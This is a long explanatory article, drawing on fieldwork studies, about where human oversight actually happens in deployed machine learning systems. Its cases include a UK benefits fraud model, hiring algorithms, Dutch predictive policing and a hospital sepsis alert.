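# Where human oversight actually sits inside deployed machine learning pipelines

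## What is human oversight, and how can fieldwork show where it happens?

Human oversight of an automated system means that a person is assigned to monitor it and can change what it does or what follows from its output. Hospitals, police forces, courts and welfare agencies cite human oversight as a safeguard when they use machine learning, which is software that learns patterns from past cases and applies them to new ones. The European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. The software is only one part of a pipeline that runs from choosing a problem and labelling data, through building and running a model, to acting on its output and hearing appeals. People can work at any of these stages, so "human oversight" can describe very different jobs.

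### One benefit claim, stage by stage

People in Britain who have claimed Universal Credit, a state benefit, can ask for an advance if they cannot wait for their first payment. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) paid 1.4 million of these advances in the financial year 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion. It used to make every claimant attend a face-to-face appointment first. Now a model estimates the probability that a request is fraudulent, and staff look at the requests that score high. DWP describes this arrangement in a public record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, but withholds many details, including the model's design and how often the department uses it. The record still contains enough information to identify six places where a person might act.

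1. Someone chooses the problem. DWP decided to predict fraud, and its reasons are the duty to protect public money and the inefficiency of checking everybody. It could have picked another target, such as which claimants a delay would hurt most.
2. Someone supplies the labels, the recorded answers from which the model learns. Here they are the outcomes of past advances. In the diagram in The Guardian's *How the DWP is using AI to check benefit claims for fraud* (2023), the result of each staff review goes back into the algorithm, so an employee who settles one claim is also labelling data for later versions.
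3. Someone sets the threshold, the score above which a request goes to staff, as the legal magazine *Counsel* explains. Lower it and more honest people wait; raise it and more fraud gets through. DWP names a senior responsible owner for the model, but not whoever draws this line.
4. Someone monitors the running system. In DWP's fairness assessment of the *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), analysts found that the model referred non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, although staff then refused both groups at equivalent rates. For some age groups it made more referrals and got fewer of them right. The department decided to retrain it. Age was the only legally protected characteristic for which DWP had enough data to check.
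5. Someone reviews the request. A DWP employee reads the available information and approves or declines the advance. The employee does not see the score. DWP does not reveal that a model made the referral, and it mixes in a control group of randomly chosen requests.
6. Someone hears the appeal. Claimants can contest a refusal by the ordinary route, and DWP has no separate process for cases in which the model played a part.

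DWP calls the review its "ultimate safeguard" and writes that there is "always a human intervention and decision". This is true only for part of the pipeline. An employee decides every request that the model flags, but nobody decides the ones that pass all the fraud controls. The same assessment describes these as "approved automatically" when it compares their waiting time with that of flagged requests. Leaving people out of these approvals may well be sensible, since the likely mistake is paying a fraudster rather than refusing someone in need.

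### In, on and out of the loop

Most writing on the subject uses three phrases for these positions. A person is in the loop when nothing happens until they act or approve. A person is on the loop when the system acts by default but they can stop or correct it. People are out of the loop when the system runs and no one is able to intervene.

Baum and Laux (2026) point out in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that "in the loop" is used so broadly that it covers both a worker labelling training examples and a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation. They replace the spatial metaphor with a causal test based on what happens if the person does nothing. If the process then can't produce a decision, the person is in the loop, which they call a gate. A person is on the loop, or a switch, if a decision comes out anyway but they could have prevented, changed or overridden it. An older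 scale of automation puts a computer that acts if a human approves just one level below a computer that acts unless a human vetoes it in time, but for Baum and Laux the human's role changes in kind between those two levels.

They count only the switch as oversight, which they call counterintuitive. They argue that someone whose click the process needs is part of the process, whereas an overseer watches it from outside, ready to step in. They define an overseer as someone who has been systematically prepared for the job and can consciously monitor and intervene, so as to reduce the system's risks substantially. A clerk who must click "approve" on every case, and does so without reading, is in the loop but neither monitors the process nor intervenes. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) summarise the taxonomy in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* and write that a gate that someone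 passes as routine "supplies no oversight at all".

Baum and Laux allow that a careful clerk whose approval a process needs can also oversee it. They consider the combination risky, because someone who has to keep a process moving has less distance from it, and they suggest adding a second, independent overseer further up the organisation. Other papers use the terms more loosely. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), which Baum and Laux co-wrote, gives a radiologist correcting an AI-generated report on one patient as an example of real-time oversight, but does not address whether the report could have gone out without the radiologist's signature. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) classifies by how much a person can contribute, and places a driver who can only accept or reject a single proposed route on the loop. Baum and Laux would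 say the driver is in the loop if the route needs the driver's approval. The label alone is therefore little guide to a person's role. One also has to ask what happens if the person does nothing and what they could change if they acted.

In the benefit advance case, the reviewing employee is a gate for each flagged request, but nobody is a gate for the whole stream of requests, since some go through automatically. The employee is also not much of an overseer of the model in Baum and Laux's sense, because DWP does not tell the employee that there is a model. It has a decent reason for this, which is to keep the score from biasing the review. The analysts behind the fairness assessment come closer to overseeing the model because they can prompt a retraining, but they cannot help a claimant whose advance came late, or never came, in the year they analysed.

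That difference comes from timing, which Baum and Laux use to distinguish three kinds of correction. In synchronous oversight, the only kind that can change the decision at hand, a person watches the system run and can stop a decision before it takes effect. In asynchronous oversight, a person reviews logs or audits afterwards, which changes only future decisions. In anticipatory oversight, a person sets limits in advance and revises them with experience. For example, nobody can step in while a car performs an emergency stop, but somebody can adjust the distance at which the brakes trigger.

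### A person intervenes, a person approves, or nobody is there

A fieldworker who follows a decision through a pipeline can find at each stage that a person intervenes, that a person approves without checking, or that nobody is there, though none of these is easy to establish.

The best evidence of intervention is an observed case in which the system recommended one thing, a person looked at something besides the recommendation, and a different thing happened. Records of overrides, which are decisions to depart from the system's recommendation, also help. *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises the EU's own institutions, advises them to log and analyse every override. It also recommends measuring how often operators detect errors and giving them authority to halt the whole system without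 fear of reprisal. A log with no overrides proves little, though. As Baum and Laux observe, someone who watches closely and rightly leaves the system alone makes no difference to that output, but would have stopped a bad one. The fieldworker therefore has to look for corrections and also for signs of checking, such as a file the reviewer opened, a call to the claimant or a question to a colleague.

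Rubber-stamping is approving outputs as routine, without a check that could have led to a different decision. In the records, it looks the same as attentive approval. A 98 per cent agreement rate is consistent with both, because reviewers should agree with a system that is usually right. Better evidence comes from comparing the time spent on a case with the length of its file, planting errors to see who catches them, or asking the same reviewers to decide without the system's advice. The EDPS recommends versions of all three.

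One reason people approve without checking is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when available evidence contradicts it. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside AI suggestions. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong.

DWP's control group offers a test for rubber-stamping, because reviewers do not know which requests the model picked and which were chosen at random. By DWP's figures, the model is about three times as effective as random selection at identifying fraud risk, judged by the reviewers' own decisions. If reviewers approved every request, or refused every request, there would be no such gap. The gap is fair evidence that reviewers are reading the files. It is weaker evidence that they reach the right answer, since the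 model learned from the outcomes of earlier requests and may simply reproduce the reviewers' habits.

A raw count of rejections doesn't show how often staff disagree with a model. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* reports on a letter to MPs in which the department's most senior official wrote that staff had rejected around 7,000 high-risk requests over three years. In each case the employee ended up agreeing with the model. To calculate a disagreement rate, one would also need the number of flagged requests that staff reviewed and paid.

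The absence of oversight is even harder to prove. In *What Should an Anthropology of Algorithms Do?*, the anthropologist Nick Seaver (2018) argues that no algorithm really runs unsupervised, and that where no human is visible "you just need to look for a bigger loop". This is good advice for a researcher, but taken literally it would make it impossible to find that nobody is there, since somebody built the system and somebody could switch it off. It is more useful to claim that no one was in a position to change a particular decision between the system's output and its effect. To support that claim, a researcher has to trace real decisions from output to effect and check at each step who had the time and authority to act.

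Human oversight depends as much on people's authority as on their presence. In 2020 the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40 per cent of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but EDPS notes that the group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

### What ethnography sees, and what it cannot

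Ethnography is research by long observation of people at work, usually combined with interviews and documents. It is useful here because a written policy describes the job as designed, which may differ from the work people actually do. Compliance checks can have the same weakness. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) imagine an auditor checking that there is a stop button and that the overseer has had training. The auditor could do this without learning whether the overseer ever notices an error. They also warn that an organisation could justify any arrangement in hindsight as the best possible one.

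Accuracy figures describe the relation between a system's inputs and outputs, but not what people do with the outputs. *The ethnographer and the algorithm* (Christin, 2020) proposes studying what changes among people when an algorithm is introduced, which a researcher can do even when the code is secret or too complex to read. In American and French newsrooms, Christin found journalists using audience-tracking software in very different ways that an audit of the software would not have revealed. Some dismissed the numbers as "vanity metrics", while others welcomed them as a form of democratic feedback. Comparing institutions, Christin and a co-author, Brayne, also found that police departments, with their strict hierarchies, implemented predictive tools more strictly than criminal courts did.

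Seaver went to the people who build such systems. At Whisper, a music recommendation company, an engineer named Brad judged his playlist algorithm by listening to its output. He adjusted the weight of features such as popularity or tempo, played the result, and asked a teammate to listen. Then the whole team tried it, then the company, then small groups of users who did not know they were testing anything. If those users listened less, the product manager might roll the change back. Seaver found that people judged the algorithm at every step before it went live and could undo changes afterwards, even though a diagram of the live service would show no human involved.

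Fieldwork is seriously limited by access. Ethnographers can study only the places that let them in, as Christin concedes, and technology companies are wary of outsiders. The organisations with the least human review may well be the least likely to admit an observer, though fieldwork at those that do admit one cannot confirm this. Some organisations attach conditions. EDPS recounts that when the Royal Statistical Society offered to help review Ofqual's grading algorithm, it met with non-disclosure agreements and limited engagement. Seaver, in *Algorithms as culture*, recommends tactics that work from an outsider's partial position and do not depend on official access, such as gathering material from off-the-record chats, press releases and the hallways of industry conferences. Such material can reveal a good deal about how engineers think, but it is less likely to show whether a particular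 reviewer opened a particular file.

Fieldwork also covers few sites. Faas and colleagues spent three months with eight tutors who reviewed an AI learning assistant's conversations with students on one university course, and they explicitly do not claim that their findings generalize. Two ethnographers at the same site would also collect different data, because people respond to who is asking. Dhanorkar and colleagues, in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), judge that most work on oversight is either conceptual or based on controlled studies of mostly artificial checking tasks, and that research on how people oversee AI in real settings is only beginning.

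A field study can take years to be published, and software teams revise their systems often. After a user complained in 2015 that Google Photos had put a racist label on a picture of him and a friend, the label was gone by the next day. DWP plans to retrain its model, so even a careful study of its reviewers in early 2025 would describe their work with an older version. Such a study's findings about the model's mistakes may not apply to the retrained version, though its findings about workload or authority may well still hold.

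Because direct observation is scarce, much of what is known about oversight comes from other sources. Interviews bring out people's reasons, but people describe their work as they remember it or as they would like it to look. Official inquiries can obtain documents that visitors would not see, usually after something has gone wrong. Journalists sometimes get more access than academics. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, for example, describes "unprecedented access" to Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair algorithm for its welfare system. Much of the record, including nearly everything public about the advances model, comes from organisations describing themselves. The claim "Staff review every flagged case" is more credible from someone who sat beside the staff for months than from the department that employs them, so anyone who reports where oversight happens has to say what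 kind of evidence they are using.

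## Who shapes a system's decisions before it is switched on?

Before the DWP's model scores its first request for an advance, people have already decided what it looks for, which past cases it learns from and how high a score sends a request to staff. Hardly anyone calls this work oversight, and it is done by people such as business analysts, data scientists, recruiters and annotators.

### How a business goal becomes a target

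*Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) breaks the formulation of a problem into three choices: what to predict (the target variable), which inputs to predict it from, and for which population. A model can only learn to predict something that somebody has recorded, so a lender who wants to know whether people are creditworthy, for instance, may settle for predicting the probability that they miss a payment.

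In *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, Passi and Barocas (2019) followed one such choice at a large American e-commerce company, where one of them worked as a data scientist for six months in 2017. One of the company's subsidiaries, which they call CarCorp, collects the details of people who want a car loan but have bad credit or little credit history, and sells these "leads" to car dealers. A project manager wanted to improve the quality of the leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

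Staff disagreed about what made a good lead. Some thought it depended on the person's salary, others on whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They agreed that a good lead brought the dealer business, and they narrowed this down to whether the dealer could finance the person. Dealers approve loans in different ways, so the task became matching each person with the dealer most likely to approve their loan.

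To predict whom dealers would approve, CarCorp needed records of their decisions, and it had few. The company processed close to two million leads in 2017, but most dealers had no reason to report back on whom they had approved. The data scientists told the business team to start collecting these decisions, and meanwhile both teams looked for something else to predict. About a tenth of the leads came with a credit score, but only as a range, and suppliers used different ranges, such as 476–525 and 451–500. While a data scientist was trying to reconcile them, the business analysts suggested that the model simply predict whether a person's score was above 500, since market analysis and word of mouth indicated that this made approval much more likely.

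The team changed the target from "which dealer will lend to this person?" to "is this person's credit score above 500?" because CarCorp had some data on the second question and very little on the first. Almost everyone has some chance of reaching a dealer under the first version, but under the second, a person with a score of 480 may never reach one, even if dealers have lent to such people before. Passi and Barocas don't conclude that the first version is fairer, since matching people to dealers' past decisions also repeats whatever biases the dealers had, and the credit rule might get dealers to consider people they used to pass over. The team never explicitly debated any of this, and its choice depended far more on cost, business requirements and the available data.

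CarCorp halted the project because the model could not distinguish between people with credit scores close to 500, so the rule presumably never prevented anyone from getting a loan. If the model had worked, a later overseer could have checked every prediction against the person's true credit score and found them all correct, without ever learning that some dealers would have lent to the people it screened out.

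### Deciding that a model is good enough

Passi and Jackson (2018), in *Trust in Data Science*, use the same fieldwork to describe a second project at the company, for a subsidiary they call DeltaTribe, which manages online customer services for businesses such as dental and veterinary practices. DeltaTribe wanted to know which of its customers were about to cancel, and two data scientists built rival models. About 30 per cent of the customers flagged by the better model did cancel, compared with about 20 per cent for the other. The director of data science was disappointed, and a business analyst at DeltaTribe had expected 80 or 90 per cent.

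The figures never improved, but the data scientists became less concerned about them. They argued that the problem was extremely hard, since a customer may cancel because the boss said so, and no dataset records that. They also changed the model to rank customers by their probability of cancelling, instead of labelling each one as likely or unlikely to cancel, so that DeltaTribe could start calling from the top. The director was open about the purpose: "By doing this we deemphasize the 30%". The change was partly spin, but a ranked list is also more useful to people who can only make a limited number of calls.

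The team then presented the results to two of DeltaTribe's business analysts. During the hour-long meeting, performance figures came up once and nobody looked at a customer's account. The analysts relied on a list of the features that weighed most in the model, and they called the results useful within minutes because the list matched what they already focused on. One of them asked why a feature that DeltaTribe considered important was not in the top ten. The project manager replied that the business might already be handling it so well that it no longer predicted cancellations. This could be true, but then a match with the analysts' intuition counted in the model's favour while a mismatch did not count against it. At the end of the meeting, the analysts agreed to a pilot test, which was a more serious check because the model could fail it.

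By contrast, the business team blocked the car-loan model, which Passi and Jackson also describe under other pseudonyms. The data scientist had reached 76 per cent accuracy only by deleting everyone in the 476–525 band, the people closest to the cut-off, for whom the prediction mattered most. He had used a neural network, whose workings are hard to trace, and he thought it "not that important" to understand how it reached its results. The director proposed a pilot, but the business team did not trust the model enough even for that and sent the data scientist back to work on it. They cited its unimpressive scores and the lack of explanation, though the missing borrowers look like the more serious flaw. They had no technical means of inspecting the model, yet they could stop it, which is more power than many reviewers of a live system have.

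### Taking the experts out and letting them back in

At CarCorp and DeltaTribe, people who knew the business sat in the meetings. Some developers have set out to work without such people. Van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman spent two years studying developers who were building a machine learning system to support hiring at a large international organisation (*When the Machine Meets the Expert*, 2021). The developers wanted to get hiring experts "out the loop". The system was supposed to outperform the experts by finding the truth in the data, and the experts' opinions would compromise that. But the developers also needed the system to be relevant to the people doing the hiring.

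The developers went back and forth between excluding the experts' knowledge and including it, and ended up with a hybrid practice that relied on both groups. Van den Broek and colleagues attribute this to mutual learning. Working closely with the technology made developers and experts reflect on how they produced their knowledge, which led the developers to change course repeatedly. On this account, the experts came back because of what people learned while building the system, rather than because a rule required a human in the loop.

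*Hiring Algorithms* (2019), by the same three researchers, describes in more detail what each group could change. They observed the work for 726 hours over seven months at a multinational they call MultiCo, which may be the same organisation. MultiCo received more than 10,000 applications a year for 100 trainee places, and its human resources (HR) team brought in an outside vendor's system to make selection less biased. Candidates played games meant to measure traits such as assertiveness. An algorithm compared their results with those of MultiCo's top performers and gave each candidate a percentage match score.

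The HR team at MultiCo had the most say before launch. It decided to use the system and asked 40 employees with top performance appraisals to play the games and provide the model for everyone else. The algorithm was therefore based on expert judgment from the start. If the employees' own managers wrote those appraisals, as is usual, a tool meant to get round managers' biases was built on managers' views of who was a good employee. The HR team also insisted on a person at every stage, and it ignored the algorithm's video interview recommendations altogether because it considered them unreliable.

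The developers and analysts built the algorithm and used a pilot to calculate the match score below which HR would reject a candidate. Managers assessed the remaining candidates, and senior managers made the final choice, but they could not easily bring back someone rejected because of the games. One sales manager wanted to hire his own intern, who had done well in the job but scored 30 per cent. He was furious and told HR that "our human assessment should be leading". HR replied that it had to treat everyone consistently.

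HR was less consistent with its own threshold. Recruiters found that a high threshold worked for popular programmes but left places unfilled on unpopular ones, so they began to make exceptions. They also let through people who had missed the threshold by a point. The HR manager disliked this and asked the AI team for a better set of thresholds that could stay fixed for a whole recruitment cycle. The AI team discovered that recruiters had started using the algorithm at different times, and that one had used the wrong version for a week.

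These lapses revealed that the sales programme in Spain had made an offer to a candidate the algorithm had never assessed, though his scores would have led to rejection under the current rules. They also revealed that human assessors had rejected candidates with match scores of 92. The HR manager wondered whether the AI assessment worked, and the manager in charge of the AI team asked whether the human assessment did. Neither could settle the question without knowing how the rejected candidates would have performed in the job.

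### How a person's judgment becomes the machine's

MultiCo's HR team was unusual in how much it could decide. *(Re)Defining Expertise in Machine Learning Development* (2023) reviewed 96 publications on machine learning systems that had involved experts or non-experts. In 25 of them, experts annotated data or were recorded in it. Only two involved an expert in deciding what the system should do.

*Who and What Drives Algorithm Development*, an ethnography of an AI start-up, describes how a professional's experience came to be treated as material for building a system. A colleague asked a radiologist how he could see that a nodule had a certain kind of edge. The radiologist said he compared it with others he had seen over the years. In a team meeting, the colleague reported that radiologists "have diagnostics in their head" and that the company could get the same diagnostics from images. The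 chief executive summed up the plan as hiring radiologists to annotate and then building.

At larger scale, annotation is an industry. *Human In/Off the Loop*, a paper for the American Sociological Association's 2026 meeting, draws on 20 weeks of fieldwork and interviews, including shadowing workers at a data annotation company in China and an AI start-up in the United States. Each item passes through several rounds of annotation, cross-checking and calibration by different teams in different places, and a person judges it in every round. With repetition, the judgments converge on one standard answer, which is passed on as impersonal data, with no credit to the people who interpreted the item.

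Suppose three annotators disagree about whether a message is a threat, and after two more rounds the file reads "threat: yes". The company trains a model on thousands of such files and announces that the model detects threats. The paper argues that firms not only hide the workers but also reclassify their contributions as something the system can do, and that engineers, founders and investors then treat the tidy data as evidence of the machine's own ability.

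Developers usually test a model on data that people labelled in the same way as the training data. As Passi and Barocas point out, if both sets contain the same mistakes, the test only measures how well the model reproduces the labels, and nobody overseeing the system later can tell from it when the model is wrong. Their example is arrests, which police officers make and some systems treat as a record of crime.

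The rounds of cross-checking let annotators disagree about an item, but not necessarily dispute the instructions. An annotator may be free to say that a message isn't a threat under the client's definition, yet have nobody to tell that the definition is bad. The evidence on this is indirect and mostly discouraging. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on American data workers by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, lists unclear evaluation metrics, time pressure and inadequate training under lack of control over work. SOMO's *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* (2026) calls the work essential but "largely precarious and invisible". People who don't know how the company grades them, and who could easily lose the job, are in a weak position to tell a client that its categories are wrong. Evidence about working conditions can't rule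 out that some firms have a good channel for such complaints.

### What a threshold does to the reviewer's day

Whoever sets a threshold also fixes roughly how many cases a reviewer will see, and how many of them will be worth seeing.

DeltaTribe's chief technology officer put numbers on it when he talked to Passi and Jackson. He spoke of contacting 2,700 customers a month, of whom perhaps 500 were going to cancel. His first wish was for a list that contained all 500, however long it was. He would worry about shortening it later, and thought a list of 1,000 with the same 500 in it would be better still. Two measures describe such a list. Recall is the share of all the cancelling customers who are on it. Precision is the share of the people on it who really will cancel. Both of his lists have a recall of 100 per cent, but precision is about 19 per cent for the longer one (500 out of 2,700)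 and 50 per cent for the shorter. The length of the list follows from these:

cases flagged = (recall × number of real cases) ÷ precision

For a given model, raising the threshold shortens the list and usually raises precision and lowers recall. If, for example, recall fell to 60 per cent and precision rose to 75, staff would get 400 names. They would waste fewer calls, but the list would miss 200 customers who were about to cancel. DeltaTribe's chief technology officer had asked its data scientists to put catching every cancellation first, but they tuned their models to avoid flagging healthy customers, so that staff would not waste effort on them.

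A manager can also choose the threshold to match the number of cases that staff can handle. MultiCo's recruiters did something similar. One explained that the threshold depended on the number of candidates, and so on "how picky we can be". The German management programme could demand a match of at least 85 per cent, while the British supply programme had to accept less. A candidate with the same score could therefore reach the assessors in one programme but not the other, because of how many other people had applied. Later assessors, however careful, work only on the cases that pass the threshold.

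### Is this control?

Whoever picks a screening system's target or threshold affects every applicant, while a recruiter who overrides a recommendation affects only one. The effect can extend beyond one organisation. Fortune (2026) reported on a study of more than 4 million job applications to 156 employers, all of which used screening algorithms from the same vendor, Pymetrics. The study found clear racial disparities in outcomes. According to Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, people who applied for several of these jobs were also more likely to be rejected from all of them than if the companies had decided independently. Of those who sent four applications, 10 per cent were rejected from all four. Some of this would probably happen with human recruiters too, since they also tend to agree about who is a weak candidate. But a vendor's design choices may lead dozens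 of companies to reject the same person, which no single recruiter could do.

The argument against is that people make these choices before any individual mistake has happened, so they cannot see one. At MultiCo, the analysts who calculated the threshold knew nothing about the sales manager's intern, and the sales manager, who knew the intern well, had no say over the threshold. Some people hardly knew they were making a choice. The analysts at CarCorp who proposed 500 as the cut-off were trying to make a tedious data-cleaning job easier. Their suggestion might have decided who could get a car loan, but it would be odd to say that they were exercising control over that.

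Both points seem right, but they concern different things. Early choices give people control over the rule a system applies, but very little over whether it suits a particular person. Whether these choices also count as what Baum and Laux call anticipatory oversight depends on whether anyone revises them afterwards. MultiCo's HR manager comes fairly close, because she heard where the threshold was causing trouble and went back to the AI team to have it changed. People are less likely to revisit a target variable in this way. Passi and Barocas quote the claim, from an earlier paper Barocas co-wrote, that teams make many of these decisions early and quickly and rarely revisit them critically. Even the HR manager's revisions would help only later applicants. To help the intern, somebody would have needed both his file and the authority to set the score aside before HR rejected him.

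## Who keeps a running system working and interprets its output?

Once a system is running, its output often reaches the official decision-maker through a worker who interprets or filters it first. This intermediary usually has little formal authority. A nurse who passes on an alert cannot order the treatment, and an analyst who summarises crime predictions cannot send out a patrol car. But the decision-maker may hear only what the intermediary passes on. In one Dutch police station, this gave a back-office department more influence over patrols than the model had, and arguably more than the managers in charge.

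### How the Dutch police predicted crime

*In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King* (Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva, 2022) reports on a 31-month ethnography of the Dutch police, which had begun using machine learning to predict where and when crimes would happen. Waardenburg's dissertation, *Behind the scenes of artificial intelligence* (2021), also covers the case. She spent 565 hours observing one station's intelligence department and sat in on 47 management meetings.

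The police's own data scientists built the Crime Anticipation System (CAS). They divided the country into squares of 125 by 125 metres and gathered three years of data for each square, with one row for every two weeks. Each row had 19 predictive variables about the population, such as the average house price, and 28 about past crime, such as the time since the last burglary. It also recorded whether a crime of the relevant type had happened in those two weeks.

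The model was a logistic regression, a standard statistical method for yes-or-no questions. It multiplies each variable by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₄₇x₄₇

Here p is the probability of a crime, the x's are the variables for one square, and the b's are weights the model learns from past data. If the probability passed a threshold, the square appeared in colour on a map, with darker colours for higher probabilities. The software automatically rebuilt the model and the map every week.

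The police wanted managers to use the map to decide where and when to send patrols, but the managers hardly looked at it. One told an intelligence officer, "You lost me at http". The lead developer, whom Waardenburg calls Dennis, had not expected the police to interpret the map themselves. *Hotspots and blind spots* (Waardenburg, Sergeeva and Huysman, 2018), an earlier paper from the same fieldwork, quotes him describing police officers as people selected for being "very eager to act and not very eager to think". He wanted someone to add context, for example that the burglars in one area might be drug users taking advantage of bad locks.

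The job went to the station's information officers, who searched police databases on request and handed over whatever they found. The work had low status, and one officer called the position a "shelter for police officers with back problems or illnesses". But they knew the databases well, so they became "intelligence officers" with more duties. Evaluators from the police academy, who had followed a test of CAS in five cities, proposed that these officers adjust predictions to local changes, such as a burglar's arrest, add details such as common methods, and explain why the model expected a crime in a particular place. The data scientists thought the officers could do all this without knowing how the model worked. "They just get the maps," one said. But it is hard to see how the officers could explain the model's predictions without that knowledge.

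### From passing on predictions to replacing them

At first the intelligence officers acted as messengers. Every week they clicked through 42 four-hour blocks for each of four types of crime, 168 selections in total, and typed each prediction into a Word document. They were afraid to leave out a prediction that might come true, and they assumed the managers knew what the predictions were based on. The managers found the lists too long and too vague to use.

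The officers then tried to become interpreters, which meant learning more about both the model and police work. They asked the data scientists for a tool that would show the reasons for each prediction. An officer named Fred wanted to use it to decide how to respond. Patrols might deter the next burglary if CAS had flagged an area because of its many past burglaries, but if it had flagged the area because the residents were rich, it would be better to warn them to improve their locks. The data scientists replied that the algorithm could not easily display the reasons, and sent a list of the variables.

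Waardenburg and her co-authors conclude that the officers could get no further because machine learning is opaque, which seems too strong for this model. In a logistic regression, anyone with access to the weights can multiply them by a square's values and see roughly how much each variable added to its score. That would have partly answered Fred's question, although it would not explain why burglars liked a street, and overlapping variables would make the contributions harder to separate. Waardenburg calls CAS a relatively basic learning algorithm. The obstacle was probably as much organisational as mathematical. The data scientists worked in another building, met the intelligence officers about twice a year, and did not take correction easily. When an officer reported that CAS was predicting car burglaries where cars were not allowed, Dennis insisted that the place was a parking area.

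The officers were more successful with the police. They printed out predictions and asked patrol officers what they thought of them. They learned that managers wanted very few predictions, with concrete detail, so they cut the list from an average of 28 time slots to five, and from 56 locations to two. They deleted burglary predictions for places with no burglaries the week before. They added notes about student housing or old locks, and included the names of possible suspects because a manager had said this would help.

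The police had kept data about individuals out of CAS to prevent profiling, but intelligence officers undid this safeguard when they manually added suspects to the same slide as the predictions. Because they did this outside the model, an audit of the model alone would have missed it.

Some of the selection had little to do with crime. *Hotspots and blind spots* describes an officer, Louisa, choosing between two hotspots that CAS produced all the time and two that had never appeared before. She and a colleague picked the new ones because they thought patrols would get bored with the same places and stop taking hotspots seriously. They had a point, since a prediction that patrols ignore is useless, but their choice could also send patrols away from the places with the most burglaries.

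In the end the officers became what Waardenburg calls curators, and mostly stopped translating the predictions. They had the local IT desk build an Excel tool that stored police reports and displayed past patterns. It could not predict anything, but they could see how it reached its figures. They would identify a problem themselves and then, in one officer's account, "double-check it with CAS". They preferred their own estimates of when crimes happened, which were not necessarily more accurate, because they were "more explainable".

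### How much did the managers still decide?

Formally, the managers made every decision and the intelligence officers only gave advice. By the end, the advice fitted on one slide, without a source. One such slide recommended testing drivers for alcohol and drugs on weekend nights. Managers looked at their phones during the presentations, then generally did what the slide recommended. Wendy, an intelligence officer, said in one conversation that they "always" followed the advice and in another that they did "most of the time". These are estimates, and she had some interest in her department's importance, but they fit what Waardenburg saw in the meetings.

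The managers did not know whose judgment they were following. The head of the intelligence department told his staff to "keep these choices away from police management", who only needed a clear recommendation. Managers kept saying that CAS gave direction to police work. Earlier, when burglaries in the station's area had fallen by 47 per cent in a year and the station had won a national award, they had largely credited the algorithm. Waardenburg notes that the fall may have had other causes, such as criminals moving into cybercrime. The fall was also weak evidence for the model because managers had been acting on a handful of predictions that their colleagues had selected and rewritten.

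Belief in the algorithm also silenced officers who may have known better. At a briefing in June 2018, patrol officers saw a suspect's name attached to a prediction of nuisance. Several objected that the man was a much more serious criminal and that watching him for nuisance was ridiculous. Their commander ended the discussion by saying that the name came from the intelligence department, so there would surely be a reasonable link. In fact, Louisa had found the man in a database and added him herself. The episode looks a lot like automation bias, although a person made the recommendation.

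In one sense, CAS had plenty of human oversight. The intelligence officers compared its predictions with other evidence and rejected most of them, which is more than many official reviewers do. But nobody oversaw the officers. The managers had the authority to question the advice, but they thought it came from a machine they could not understand. The data scientists thought the officers were explaining the model's predictions, so they had no reason to ask how often the officers rejected them. A log of the managers' decisions would have shown them agreeing with "the system" almost every week.

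These findings all come from one station, and others may have used CAS differently. But near the end of the fieldwork, intelligence officers from around the country agreed at a meeting that they needed to substitute predictions, so the station was probably not an isolated case.

### The patrol officers who write the data

CAS learned from crime reports that patrol officers write. For another chapter of her dissertation, Waardenburg spent eight months with a city's emergency response department, joining more than 100 shifts. Officers spent about three hours of a nine-hour shift on reports. The software attached officers' call signs to every event the control centre sent them to, so their chiefs could see which reports were missing.

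Officers therefore began avoiding the events. They set their radios to "unavailable" when they were free, and they didn't respond to a bicycle theft near the end of a night shift because it meant hours of typing. One night the control centre asked for help and nobody answered. The dispatcher then explained that several men were pushing a screaming girl into a car. At least five pairs of officers became available and filled the radio channel, so the pair closest to the scene could not report where they were and drove past the place without knowing where to look.

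Officers also left things out because they worried that a label such as "shoplifter" would follow someone for years. If a first-time thief had taken an energy drink and a chocolate bar, officers might persuade the shop owner to settle for a fine and a ban, so that the person never entered the database.

Patrol officers thus have some control over what a later model can learn, but they use it to deal with the paperwork or the person in front of them, without knowing which predictions might change. It is uncertain how much this affected CAS, because the clearest examples are shoplifting and bicycle theft, while CAS concentrated on crimes such as burglary and robbery, which citizens often report.

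### The nurses who phone the doctors

Sepsis Watch, a system at Duke University Hospital in North Carolina, also depends on an intermediary, but this one works under stricter rules. Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that can destroy organs within hours, and no single test confirms it. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) describes how its writers built a deep learning model to detect sepsis early in emergency patients. They report on their own product, though one of them, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, had independent funding to study its use.

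An earlier warning system at Duke had worn out the staff. *The Stakes of Uncertainty* (Elish, 2018) reports that nurses dismissed 63.4 per cent of its alerts. Sendak and colleagues report that 86 per cent of notifications were cancelled and that the pop-up appeared more than 100 times a day for some patients. For Sepsis Watch, the team decided that a nurse would look at the alerts and telephone the doctor.

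The model calculates a risk score for every adult patient each hour. Patients who score above 60 per cent appear in red on an iPad, and those who already meet the criteria for sepsis appear in black. A nurse from the hospital's rapid response team checks the iPad and must call the emergency physician about every patient in either group. The physician, who does not see the app, decides whether to treat the patient for sepsis. The nurse records the decision and tracks any treatment on the iPad until it is complete. The nurse may not diagnose or treat sepsis, and cannot clear a patient from the list without calling the physician.

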